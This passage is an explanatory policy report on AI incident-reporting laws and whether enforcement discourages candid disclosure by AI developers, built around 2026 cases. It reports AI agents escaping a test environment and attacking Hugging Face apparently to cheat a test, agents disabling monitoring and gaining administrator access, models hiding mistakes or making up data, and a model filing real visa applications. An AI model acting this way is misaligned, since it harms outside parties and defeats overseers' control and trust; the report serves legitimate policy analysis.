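# How dual-purpose outreach and incident reporting affect disclosure by AI developers and researchers

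## What AI developers are asked to report, and who may use the answers

Incident reporting is the practice of telling an authority, an industry body or the public about a technology's failures and close calls, so that others can avoid repeating them. Airlines and hospitals have done it for decades, but AI developers are newer to it. California's governor signed the state's reporting law in September 2025, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and three US federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026. Some bodies that receive these reports can punish the company that sends them, or pass them to an office that can. Developers and researchers who know this may disclose less, or disclose it later, than they otherwise would, though how far they do so is an open question.

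In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when that copy failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report of such an event sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Anyone trying to prevent the next failure needs these details, but so does a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when.

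A developer would probably struggle to write a version that served only the engineers, because the sequence of warnings and decisions that explains a failure would also show any negligence. Some specialists want reports to serve both purposes. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised AI agent should contain (an agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision). They list several possible uses for such a report, including reproducing the failure, assessing liability and supplying evidence for legal proceedings.

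### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or work on one, caused harm or crossed a boundary that its operator had set. Official definitions vary. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events in which harm occurred. The October 2026 practices, written by the standards agency NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), focus instead on loss of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the definition of a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator imposed. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker caused it by hiding instructions in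 material the agent read.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Near misses are worth collecting because they happen more often than accidents and can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing.

A report is mandatory if a law requires it, usually with a deadline and a penalty for not reporting, and voluntary otherwise. External safety engagement is broader than either kind of reporting. It means letting outsiders, such as independent evaluators or government institutes, examine models and records or interview staff for safety purposes. An evaluator with this access may see things the company would never have reported.

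Enforcement means any official action against the reporter, such as a fine, a civil suit or criminal prosecution. It excludes private lawsuits, although a private plaintiff can use the same document just as well. A chilling effect is a drop in lawful or useful behaviour, here disclosure, caused by fear of legal consequences.

Dual-purpose outreach is contact by an authority that seeks cooperation for safety while it, or a body it shares information with, may use what it learns for enforcement. The term resembles "dual-use technology", which refers to tools or materials with both civilian and military uses, or both benign and harmful ones, but here "dual" describes the purposes of the person asking the questions. The developer may not know which purpose will take priority. Soon after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers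 that they must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later it gave Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, the job of working out how they should do so. The resulting process may be dual-purpose, depending on who else will see the reports and on what terms.

### Four decisions that make up candour

Candour is how fully, accurately and promptly a person or organisation discloses what it knows, including whether it looked for the problem at all. Separating candour into four decisions is useful because fear of enforcement could affect one but not the others, and because the law has much more influence over some than others.

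Reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Under the New York wording, a company cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion, but it must still have the facts. A developer that keeps few logs, or keeps good logs that nobody reads, may never trigger the deadline. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, according to a column in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and the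 company told the police within about two weeks of noticing. A deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened the 72 days.

Some of the reporting triggers leave room for judgement. Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could honestly disagree about whether a given episode meets that test, and a lawyer who expects the state attorney general to read the report has a reason to interpret the test narrowly. The penalty for not reporting is a weak incentive to report. It applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, and is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

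A developer that reports an incident early has incomplete facts, and a wrong statement can itself be an offence. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may also amend a report later. This gives decent protection to a developer that reports fast and gets a detail wrong, but a court would later judge what was reasonable with more information than the developer had. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models stages the reports. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the schedule as a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

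California and New York require the same four items in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A single paragraph could cover all four. Companies that sign the EU code must report much more, including the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause.

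In the United States, the detailed records mostly stay in the developer's own files. Under the federal practices, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, the model's reasoning traces and records of actions that safeguards rejected, and should write an after-action report before restarting. Litigants can ask for those files. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, notes that the federal document does not address privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. It recommends having lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve what protection there is. This is ordinary legal advice, not evidence of how companies behave, but a company that follows it will have lawyers overseeing the written account of what went wrong before any regulator asks about it.

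### Why a count of reports does not measure candour

The tempting way to find out whether developers have become more or less candid is to count their reports. The trouble is that the count is a product of several things. Let N be the number of reportable events in a year, d the share of them that developers detect, and r the share of detected events that they report. Then

reports = N × d × r.

Developers' willingness to report known problems can halve without changing the number of reports. Suppose there are 100 events in the first year, and developers detect 40 per cent of them and report half of those, which gives 20 reports. In the second year there are another 100 events, and better monitoring detects 80 per cent of them, but the developers' lawyers have become nervous and let only a quarter of those be reported, which again gives 20. An observer can just as easily make the reverse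 mistake. If models become better behaved, there are fewer events and so fewer reports, which the observer may misread as developers withholding more.

The detected share d is also hard to interpret because it mixes candour with ability. A developer may miss an event because it chose not to look or because no tools available at the time could have detected it, and d is the same in both cases.

The number of filings also depends on the rules. New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, so filings there can only rise from zero, whether or not developers become more candid. Definitions matter even more. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the visa applications would be hard to fit under its law. But Hoefer thinks they look much like a control incident as the federal agencies define it. Differences between California's filings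 and the federal ones would therefore mostly reflect different definitions.

Existing tallies of AI incidents are hard to compare and probably incomplete. The TechRadar column, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. The author's own tally is more than 80. The author built it from the laboratories' own reports and from documented instances, so some of the difference may come from how one divides an episode into separate incidents. The difference therefore does not show that 50 incidents were concealed, and the author's company sells security services. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, the main public databases rely on incidents the media have reported, which are probably a small fraction of the total. Their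 counts will therefore vary with the amount of press coverage.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, aggregated figures on critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. These figures will be better than current counts, but they will still give only the product of the three terms. Separating the terms requires a record of events that does not depend on the developer, such as an outside audit or the affected party's logs. The false tip, for instance, was in a Philadelphia police system whether or not Anthropic mentioned it.

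### Forms of protection

Designers of reporting systems have five main ways to reassure the people who report.

- Confidentiality means that the recipient keeps the report from the public, for instance through an exemption from public-records law.
- De-identification means removing from a report whatever would reveal who made it.
- A use restriction is a rule that information in a report may not serve as evidence, or as grounds for action, against the reporter.
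- A safe harbour is a promise that officials will not penalise those who meet stated conditions, such as prompt reporting, for the conduct covered.
- A recipient without enforcement powers is a body that can learn from a report but cannot itself punish anyone, as with NASA, which runs the American aviation reporting system and does not license pilots.

These protections differ in strength. A use restriction is weaker than a safe harbour because it protects only the report, not the conduct, so a prosecutor who finds the same facts elsewhere can still prosecute. De-identification works well when any of thousands of pilots or nurses could have filed a report, but it may be nearly useless for frontier AI, because only a few companies train the largest models and a description of the model is often enough to identify its developer. Reporting to a body without enforcement powers offers little protection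 if that body can forward the report to one that has them.

An organisation makes a self-disclosure when it reports its own violation to the authority that can punish it. Leniency is the reduced or waived penalty it gets in exchange.

Confidentiality and protection from enforcement are separate safeguards, though they are easily confused because both come under headings like "protection of reports". An exemption from public-records law keeps a report away from journalists, competitors and investors, but does not restrict an attorney general who already holds a copy. Confidentiality therefore offers almost nothing to a company that fears prosecution, though it may satisfy one that mainly fears embarrassment.

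### The channels open to developers in December 2026

| Channel | Who receives the report | Trigger | Exempt from public-records law? | Bar on use in enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, police or another suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | Critical safety incident; 15 days from discovery | Yes | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A new state office; the same 24-hour rule | Critical safety incident; 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Yes | None in the reporting section |
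| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model | Serious incident with a high-risk system | General duty of confidentiality on authorities (Article 78) | None known; recipients also enforce the Act |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | AI Office | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk; 2 to 15 days | As above | None known; recipient also enforces the Act |
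| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA | Control incident or near miss | No special exemption | None |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (voluntary) | Other member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Not applicable between private companies | None known |

California's rules on who may use incident reports could worry a developer's general counsel. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the reporter's legal exposure. The Act also preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, so it would not stop an official from acting on evidence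 in a report of, for example, a breach of consumer-protection law. The California Legislature also encouraged developers to voluntarily report incidents with models too small for the mandatory rule. Those reports go to the same office, and officials may share and use them in the same way.

California's SB 53 addresses chilling effects on employees. It bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents who report dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and a court weighing an injunction in such a case must consider the chilling effect on other employees. No parallel provision protects the company. This asymmetry can be defended on the grounds that the employee is risking a livelihood to expose someone else's conduct, while the company is describing its own. Protecting employees may also make the company more forthcoming, since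 an employee may lawfully reveal an incident that it hides.

In New York, reporting is more closely linked to enforcement. The office that receives the reports may share them with other government bodies and "shall consider" sending them, as appropriate, to the attorney general, who brings penalty cases under the Act. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The Act gives private parties no right to sue under it, but it does not address suits under other laws. The state opened its online portal for developers on 10 November 2026.

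In Europe, who receives a report depends on what the company makes. Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The wider requirements for those systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For developers of the largest general-purpose models, the code of practice is more important. Pustozerova and colleagues call it the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. Signing the code is optional, but it details a duty in Article 55 that binds these developers whether or not they sign.

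The federal practices come closest to offering a recipient without enforcement powers. NIST sets standards, the NSA gathers intelligence and secures systems, and neither fines AI developers. The practices are also the only government channel in the table that expressly invites reports of near misses. But voluntary guidance cannot bind Justice Department prosecutors, and only a statute can create an exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act. Existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information, may cover some reports. Developers are also supposed to meet their legal duties first, including any reports owed to CISA and law enforcement, so investigators may already know about an event when NIST receives the voluntary account. The National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care and that the new definitions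 will shape what litigants demand from companies' files. If so, a frank near-miss report could also serve as an admission that the company fell short of that benchmark.

Companies can share information with each other instead of with officials. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to share information on exploitable flaws, attempts to gain access to or manipulate frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works in detail and how much companies use it. A court can order companies to produce what they sent to one another, even through a private forum.

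### Bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is a pending federal bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June as H.R. 9477. It would give designated developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or gain unauthorised access, whether or not anybody was hurt. They would also have to report near misses, but only where luck rather than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. Failure to comply could cost up to $2 million, and each further day would be a separate offence.

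In return, the developer would get explicit limits on how its reports could be used. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, in civil or criminal cases, and opponents could not obtain it through discovery. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The Secretary could share reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but the restrictions would still apply. The reports would also be exempt from federal and state public-records laws.

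The protection has limits that matter to anyone deciding how much to write down. It covers only the report and material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it, which would leave out most engineering logs and probably an after-action report that the company needed for its own repairs. Its wording protects the company but not the individual engineers whose decisions the report describes. Someone can also still establish liability from information obtained independently, so the parties would end up arguing about whether a lead came from the report.

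The bill lets agencies use reports to respond to, mitigate or prevent risks to public safety and national security, but bars them from using the information "to regulate" the developer. One objection is that this ban appears to stop officials from fixing a defect they have just learned about. Courts would have to decide where prevention ends and regulation begins.

The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) recorded no amendments as of July. A larger bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is before the same committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. It would require reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and would omit California's condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury to be reportable.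 Its reporting section does not restrict how the reports may be used. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and those who did could sue developers that broke the reporting rules for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is meant to displace California's and New York's laws and a similar one in Illinois.

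Obernolte said in September that a hearing might come in November and that the pieces of the wider AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the committee ever tried to merge Moran's bill with the FRONTIER Act, it would have to choose between Moran's provision barring state attorneys general from using an incident report against the developer that filed it and the FRONTIER Act's provision letting them request a copy of every report.

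## What happened when AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

None of the limits in Representative Moran's bill were law in 2026, so officials were free to use against OpenAI and Anthropic what the companies disclosed about their incidents that year. In November, California's attorney general did so in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The year is therefore a rough test of whether developers disclose less once officials start acting on their disclosures. It is rough because there are few cases and much of the information about what OpenAI held back comes from the state suing it.

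### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find clues on how to cheat the test. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

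Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI followed on 21 July, announcing what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). By then Hugging Face and the FBI knew of the attack, and investigators would probably have traced it to OpenAI before long. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how candid OpenAI is about events that only OpenAI knows of.

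OpenAI's announcement was fairly prompt, though. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its models had carried out the hack. Most of the delay therefore came before the company knew, and it probably announced the hack within about a week of finding out.

OpenAI revised its account over the following weeks, adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services and later clarifying that certain other incidents were separate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are not a sign that public reporting failed, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and when. That seems right, but a plaintiff can also use each correction to show what the company had earlier got wrong or left out.

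The biggest revision was to the number of agents. Early accounts described one or two, but the outside review that came out in late August found that roughly 700 had attacked, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI may not have known the full number in July. Its own investigation was still going on when the outside reviewers arrived, and they describe its understanding as changing alongside theirs.

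### METR's six days at OpenAI

Those reviewers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had already given METR access earlier in the year, when METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a general risk assessment, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). Cooperating with an investigation of a live incident left OpenAI more exposed, because the investigation focused on what had gone wrong at one named company.

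Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their work and was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

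OpenAI decided what the investigation covered. It set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers concentrated on the last week of that period. Four matters were out of scope:

- earlier incidents during the training of models
- a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure
- the way OpenAI had conducted its investigation
- the repairs it was planning.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claims in it.

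OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text discloses. The cuts it describes concerned intellectual property. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response.

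The limits on the assessment's scope could reflect concern about a negligence claim, since earlier incidents bear on whether the company had warning, and the conduct of its investigation bears on what it did once it knew. They could also reflect practical constraints, since the original plan was to show visitors around an enormous dataset in two days. METR gives no sign that liability determined the scope, which included some activity from before the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for the assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, has.

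The reviewers first visited OpenAI from 29 to 31 July. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company threatening action. OpenAI then invited the reviewers back twice, on 5 and 6 August to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and on 15 and 16 August to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. Even if the letter made OpenAI more wary of outsiders, the company continued to give them access, and METR had more material after the letter than before it.

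A footnote in METR's review is the closest thing in this episode to direct testimony of a chilling effect. The reviewers write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They do not mention lawsuits, and bad press could equally deter a company. Even so, METR depends on such invitations and has acknowledged that concern about discouraging them affected how it wrote a public document, which can happen even if the company's lawyers remove nothing.

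### From a letter to a lawsuit

The attorneys general's letter to OpenAI of 3 August shows how quickly a disclosure can become the basis for an investigation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The attorneys general relied on press reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own incident post. They told OpenAI to preserve evidence in 11 categories, some of which borrow wording from its post. For instance, OpenAI had volunteered that its models had found and used publicly exposed credentials on other services. The attorneys general quoted that phrase and asked OpenAI to keep every document about any such case.

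Two of the categories cover what an honest internal inquiry produces. One is any internal review or investigation of the attack, and the other is any concern, complaint or recommendation about additional safeguards in testing, including proposals for more human monitoring. An engineer who writes a memo of either kind now knows that state lawyers may read it. But the letter also warns of penalties for failing to preserve evidence, which makes deleting logs riskier, and it demands that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing.

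In the letter, the attorneys general also ask OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced exploitation until it can show that it runs them safely. This could affect whether a developer looks for problems at all, which is the first decision involved in candour. A company that ran no such tests would have fewer alarming results to report. The attorneys general had a reasonable answer to this concern, because the test itself caused the harm in July.

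The same month, the attorney general of Alabama, one of the 15 states, subpoenaed OpenAI for records in an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state's complaint dates his subpoena to 30 September. That date is probably right, because it comes from the office that served the subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports that Bonta's office places the subpoena in September. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts it in October, which may be when the news became public. OpenAI's spokesperson,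 Drew Pusateri, said at the time that the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident.

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, 47 days after the date of the subpoena. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he was the first state attorney general to sue over the cyberattacks. The suit brings claims under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

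California is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements or the customers who relied on them. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking an injunction, which could give a judge a say in how the company tests its models. A developer deciding how much to disclose would probably fear the injunction most.

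### Where California got its facts

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* draws heavily on information that OpenAI had published or allowed others to publish. Some of it also came from victims, outside researchers and OpenAI's dealings with the attorney general's office.

| What California alleges | Where the information came from |
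|---|---|
| OpenAI found out about the attack only when Hugging Face told it | OpenAI's own account |
| About 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack | Figures that METR published |
| The agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days | Hugging Face's technical reconstruction |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI had described an attack on its infrastructure at Black Hat, a security conference |
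| Agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's report in early October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research report about a month later |
| Agents broke into code databases, public websites and foreign government databases | OpenAI and third parties |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office |
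| There is a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon | A statement by current and former employees |

OpenAI admitted METR voluntarily and had the right to strike non-public information from its report. Less than three months later, the report's headline figures appeared in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. California might have obtained them anyway, since OpenAI published its own report on the same day and the state had subpoena power. But a general counsel at another company, deciding whether to admit an evaluator, could fairly conclude that a prosecutor can use what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators also have other contact with officials. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) points out that METR has testified to Congress about how frontier companies monitor the models they test.

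California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for by its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. The suit uses OpenAI's later disclosures as evidence that its earlier assurances were untrue. Under this theory, a developer that had promised less would face less legal risk, even if it disclosed just as much afterwards. The suit may therefore discourage companies from making specific claims about their safeguards more than it discourages them from disclosing incidents.

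Bonta's office would deny that it punished candour. In its complaint, the office criticises OpenAI for not being transparent with regulators "so that these loss-of-control incidents can be analyzed and prevented", and the state wanted details partly to work out suitable fixes. The outreach was dual-purpose because the office gave prevention as its reason for requesting information but also had the power to sue, which it used. OpenAI could not have given a full answer to help with prevention without also supplying evidence for a lawsuit.

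### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's most damaging claim about OpenAI's candour is that, by the time of the suit, the company had publicly reported only 27 incidents of losing control of its agents during testing, although it told the attorney general's office that there had been more than 80. International Business Times UK reported both figures. The higher figure also exceeds the number that outside researchers had found independently, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

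If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI made public about a third of detected events at most. A tally of reports normally can't show that share. Outsiders had found fewer than 80 events, so the total includes some that nobody outside the company seems to have known about until OpenAI told investigators. How a company handles such events is the best evidence of its candour, because it can stay silent about them with little risk of being contradicted.

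Some of the difference could have innocent explanations. The two counts may use different definitions, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack on anyone. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity since the summer, so it may have discovered some incidents only recently and still have been investigating them. It may also have told the people affected without telling the public. OpenAI says it notified affected organisations, and it gave the state, among other material, redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about security incidents, some of which could be those notices.

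It is harder for OpenAI to argue that undisclosed incidents were too trivial to report. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, on 16 September, the company had disclosed six further incidents, in which models hid mistakes or made up data, and had set out how it would report such cases from then on. Reuters quoted its promise to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". A company that follows this rule should not leave out events because they look minor. It might still need time to investigate them, and two months is not long for dozens of complicated cases.

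OpenAI did not explain the difference in its public reply. Pusateri complained that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major laboratories have found. He pointed to the company's detailed technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

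The state gives a very different account of that engagement, alleging that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and the redacted communications. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS reports. These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit. Companies also commonly negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, so an incomplete answer after 47 days could be ordinary legal caution rather than an attempt to hide something. In either case, the state received much less information than it wanted.

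The number still came out through the investigation. In its introduction to the complaint, California calls it an admission to the attorney general's office but does not specify whether a subpoena compelled it. OpenAI had not included that total in any of its voluntary disclosures. An authority that can punish may therefore learn things that a purely cooperative one would not, even if it gets only a count, not the full account of each case that an engineer would want.

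### Anthropic's disclosures in October

Anthropic disclosed at least some embarrassing events even though it knew an attorney general was examining it. In September, Attorney General Bonta said at a public conference that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In October, Anthropic disclosed its visa applications and its false police tip, both of which involved government systems.

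In the Philadelphia case, 72 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, and the company then took two weeks to tell the police. Fear of enforcement could explain the two weeks, but so could the time it takes to establish what a model did. It could explain the 72 days only if it had discouraged Anthropic from monitoring its models, and there is no evidence that it had. The Hugging Face attack followed the same pattern over a shorter period. In both cases, better monitoring would have saved more time than any legal protection for the report.

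A company could find the Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate reports reassuring because the force asked for more reports and announced no penalty for those it had already received. It could also read the demand as a warning that officials would hold the next delay against the company. KPBS notes that the wider agreement on responsible development that major companies signed with the White House is not binding. Even if it were, it might not bind a state attorney general.

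### Did enforcement reduce disclosure?

OpenAI's disclosures and the official actions against it alternated through the second half of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Disclosure or access |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces the attack |
| 29 to 31 July | | METR's first visit |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general demand that OpenAI preserve evidence | |
| 5 to 16 August | | METR returns twice and receives more data |
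| August | Alabama issues a subpoena | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI's technical report and METR's assessment |
| September | California opens an investigation | |
| 16 September | | Six more incidents and a reporting framework |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena | |
| Early October | | Report on agents that suppressed monitoring |
| Early November | | Research on the difficulty of supervising capable models |
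| 16 November | California sues | OpenAI names four outside evaluators |

OpenAI kept publishing unflattering material after the letter, the first subpoenas and the opening of California's investigation. In early October, within days of California's subpoena, it reported that agents deployed inside the company could disable the systems monitoring them. This record does not fit the strongest version of the chilling claim, that developers stop disclosing once officials show an interest. Outside access also grew. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release.

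More publications do not necessarily mean more candour, though. After July, OpenAI searched its records for misbehaviour much harder than before, so it had more to report. The number of published incidents could have risen even if the company had become choosier about which to publish. The 27 public incidents are not enough to tell whether this happened without a similar comparison from before July, which is not available. Large reports also take weeks to prepare, so OpenAI may have largely finished the October report before the subpoena arrived.

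OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and its staff answered METR's questions. The state, if its account is accurate, got blog posts and redacted letters. Since only the state could punish OpenAI, this contrast suggests that enforcement makes developers disclose less. It is the best evidence in the record for that claim, but it has weaknesses. METR asked about a single incident over a period that OpenAI had chosen, while the state wanted information about every incident. METR also accepted OpenAI's right to cut its text, which gave OpenAI some control over where the material went. The state offered no similar control and could publish exhibits in court. OpenAI might also have been guarded with the state merely to protect trade secrets.

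According to Reuters, OpenAI and other developers often reported escapes by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. But these delays did not always coincide with enforcement, since some of the incidents happened before any attorney general had taken an interest. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

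Other pressures pushed companies to disclose, and discovery by outsiders was probably the strongest. Hugging Face exposed the July attack, journalists found people inside OpenAI who described earlier warning signs, and researchers went looking for more incidents. A company that expects somebody else to reveal an event gains little by hiding it and may look better for speaking first. Companies also faced political pressure, as members of Congress debated mandatory security audits and the White House wanted immediate reports. Securities law also requires a developer preparing to sell shares to the public to describe material risks to investors, who can sue over omissions. It is unclear how much that duty contributed to disclosure in 2026.

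Enforcement may also have put pressure on developers to disclose. When Bonta's office sued, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, which makes employees more likely to reveal what a company has not. The comparison of 80 with 27 also gives other developers a reason to publish their full counts before an investigator asks for them. But California's use of OpenAI's October and November reports could just as easily lead them to write less down. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, too recent to have visibly changed what companies publish.

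## What economic theory predicts about reporting on oneself

Economic models from the 1990s and 2000 explain why a developer that has watched California sue OpenAI might rationally publish more or write less down. In each, a company compares the expected cost of reporting a violation to an authority with the expected cost of staying silent. The models' predictions seem to conflict on whether enforcement helps or hurts disclosure, mostly because some models concern violations the company already knows about and others concern those it would have to look for.

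### Reporting a known violation

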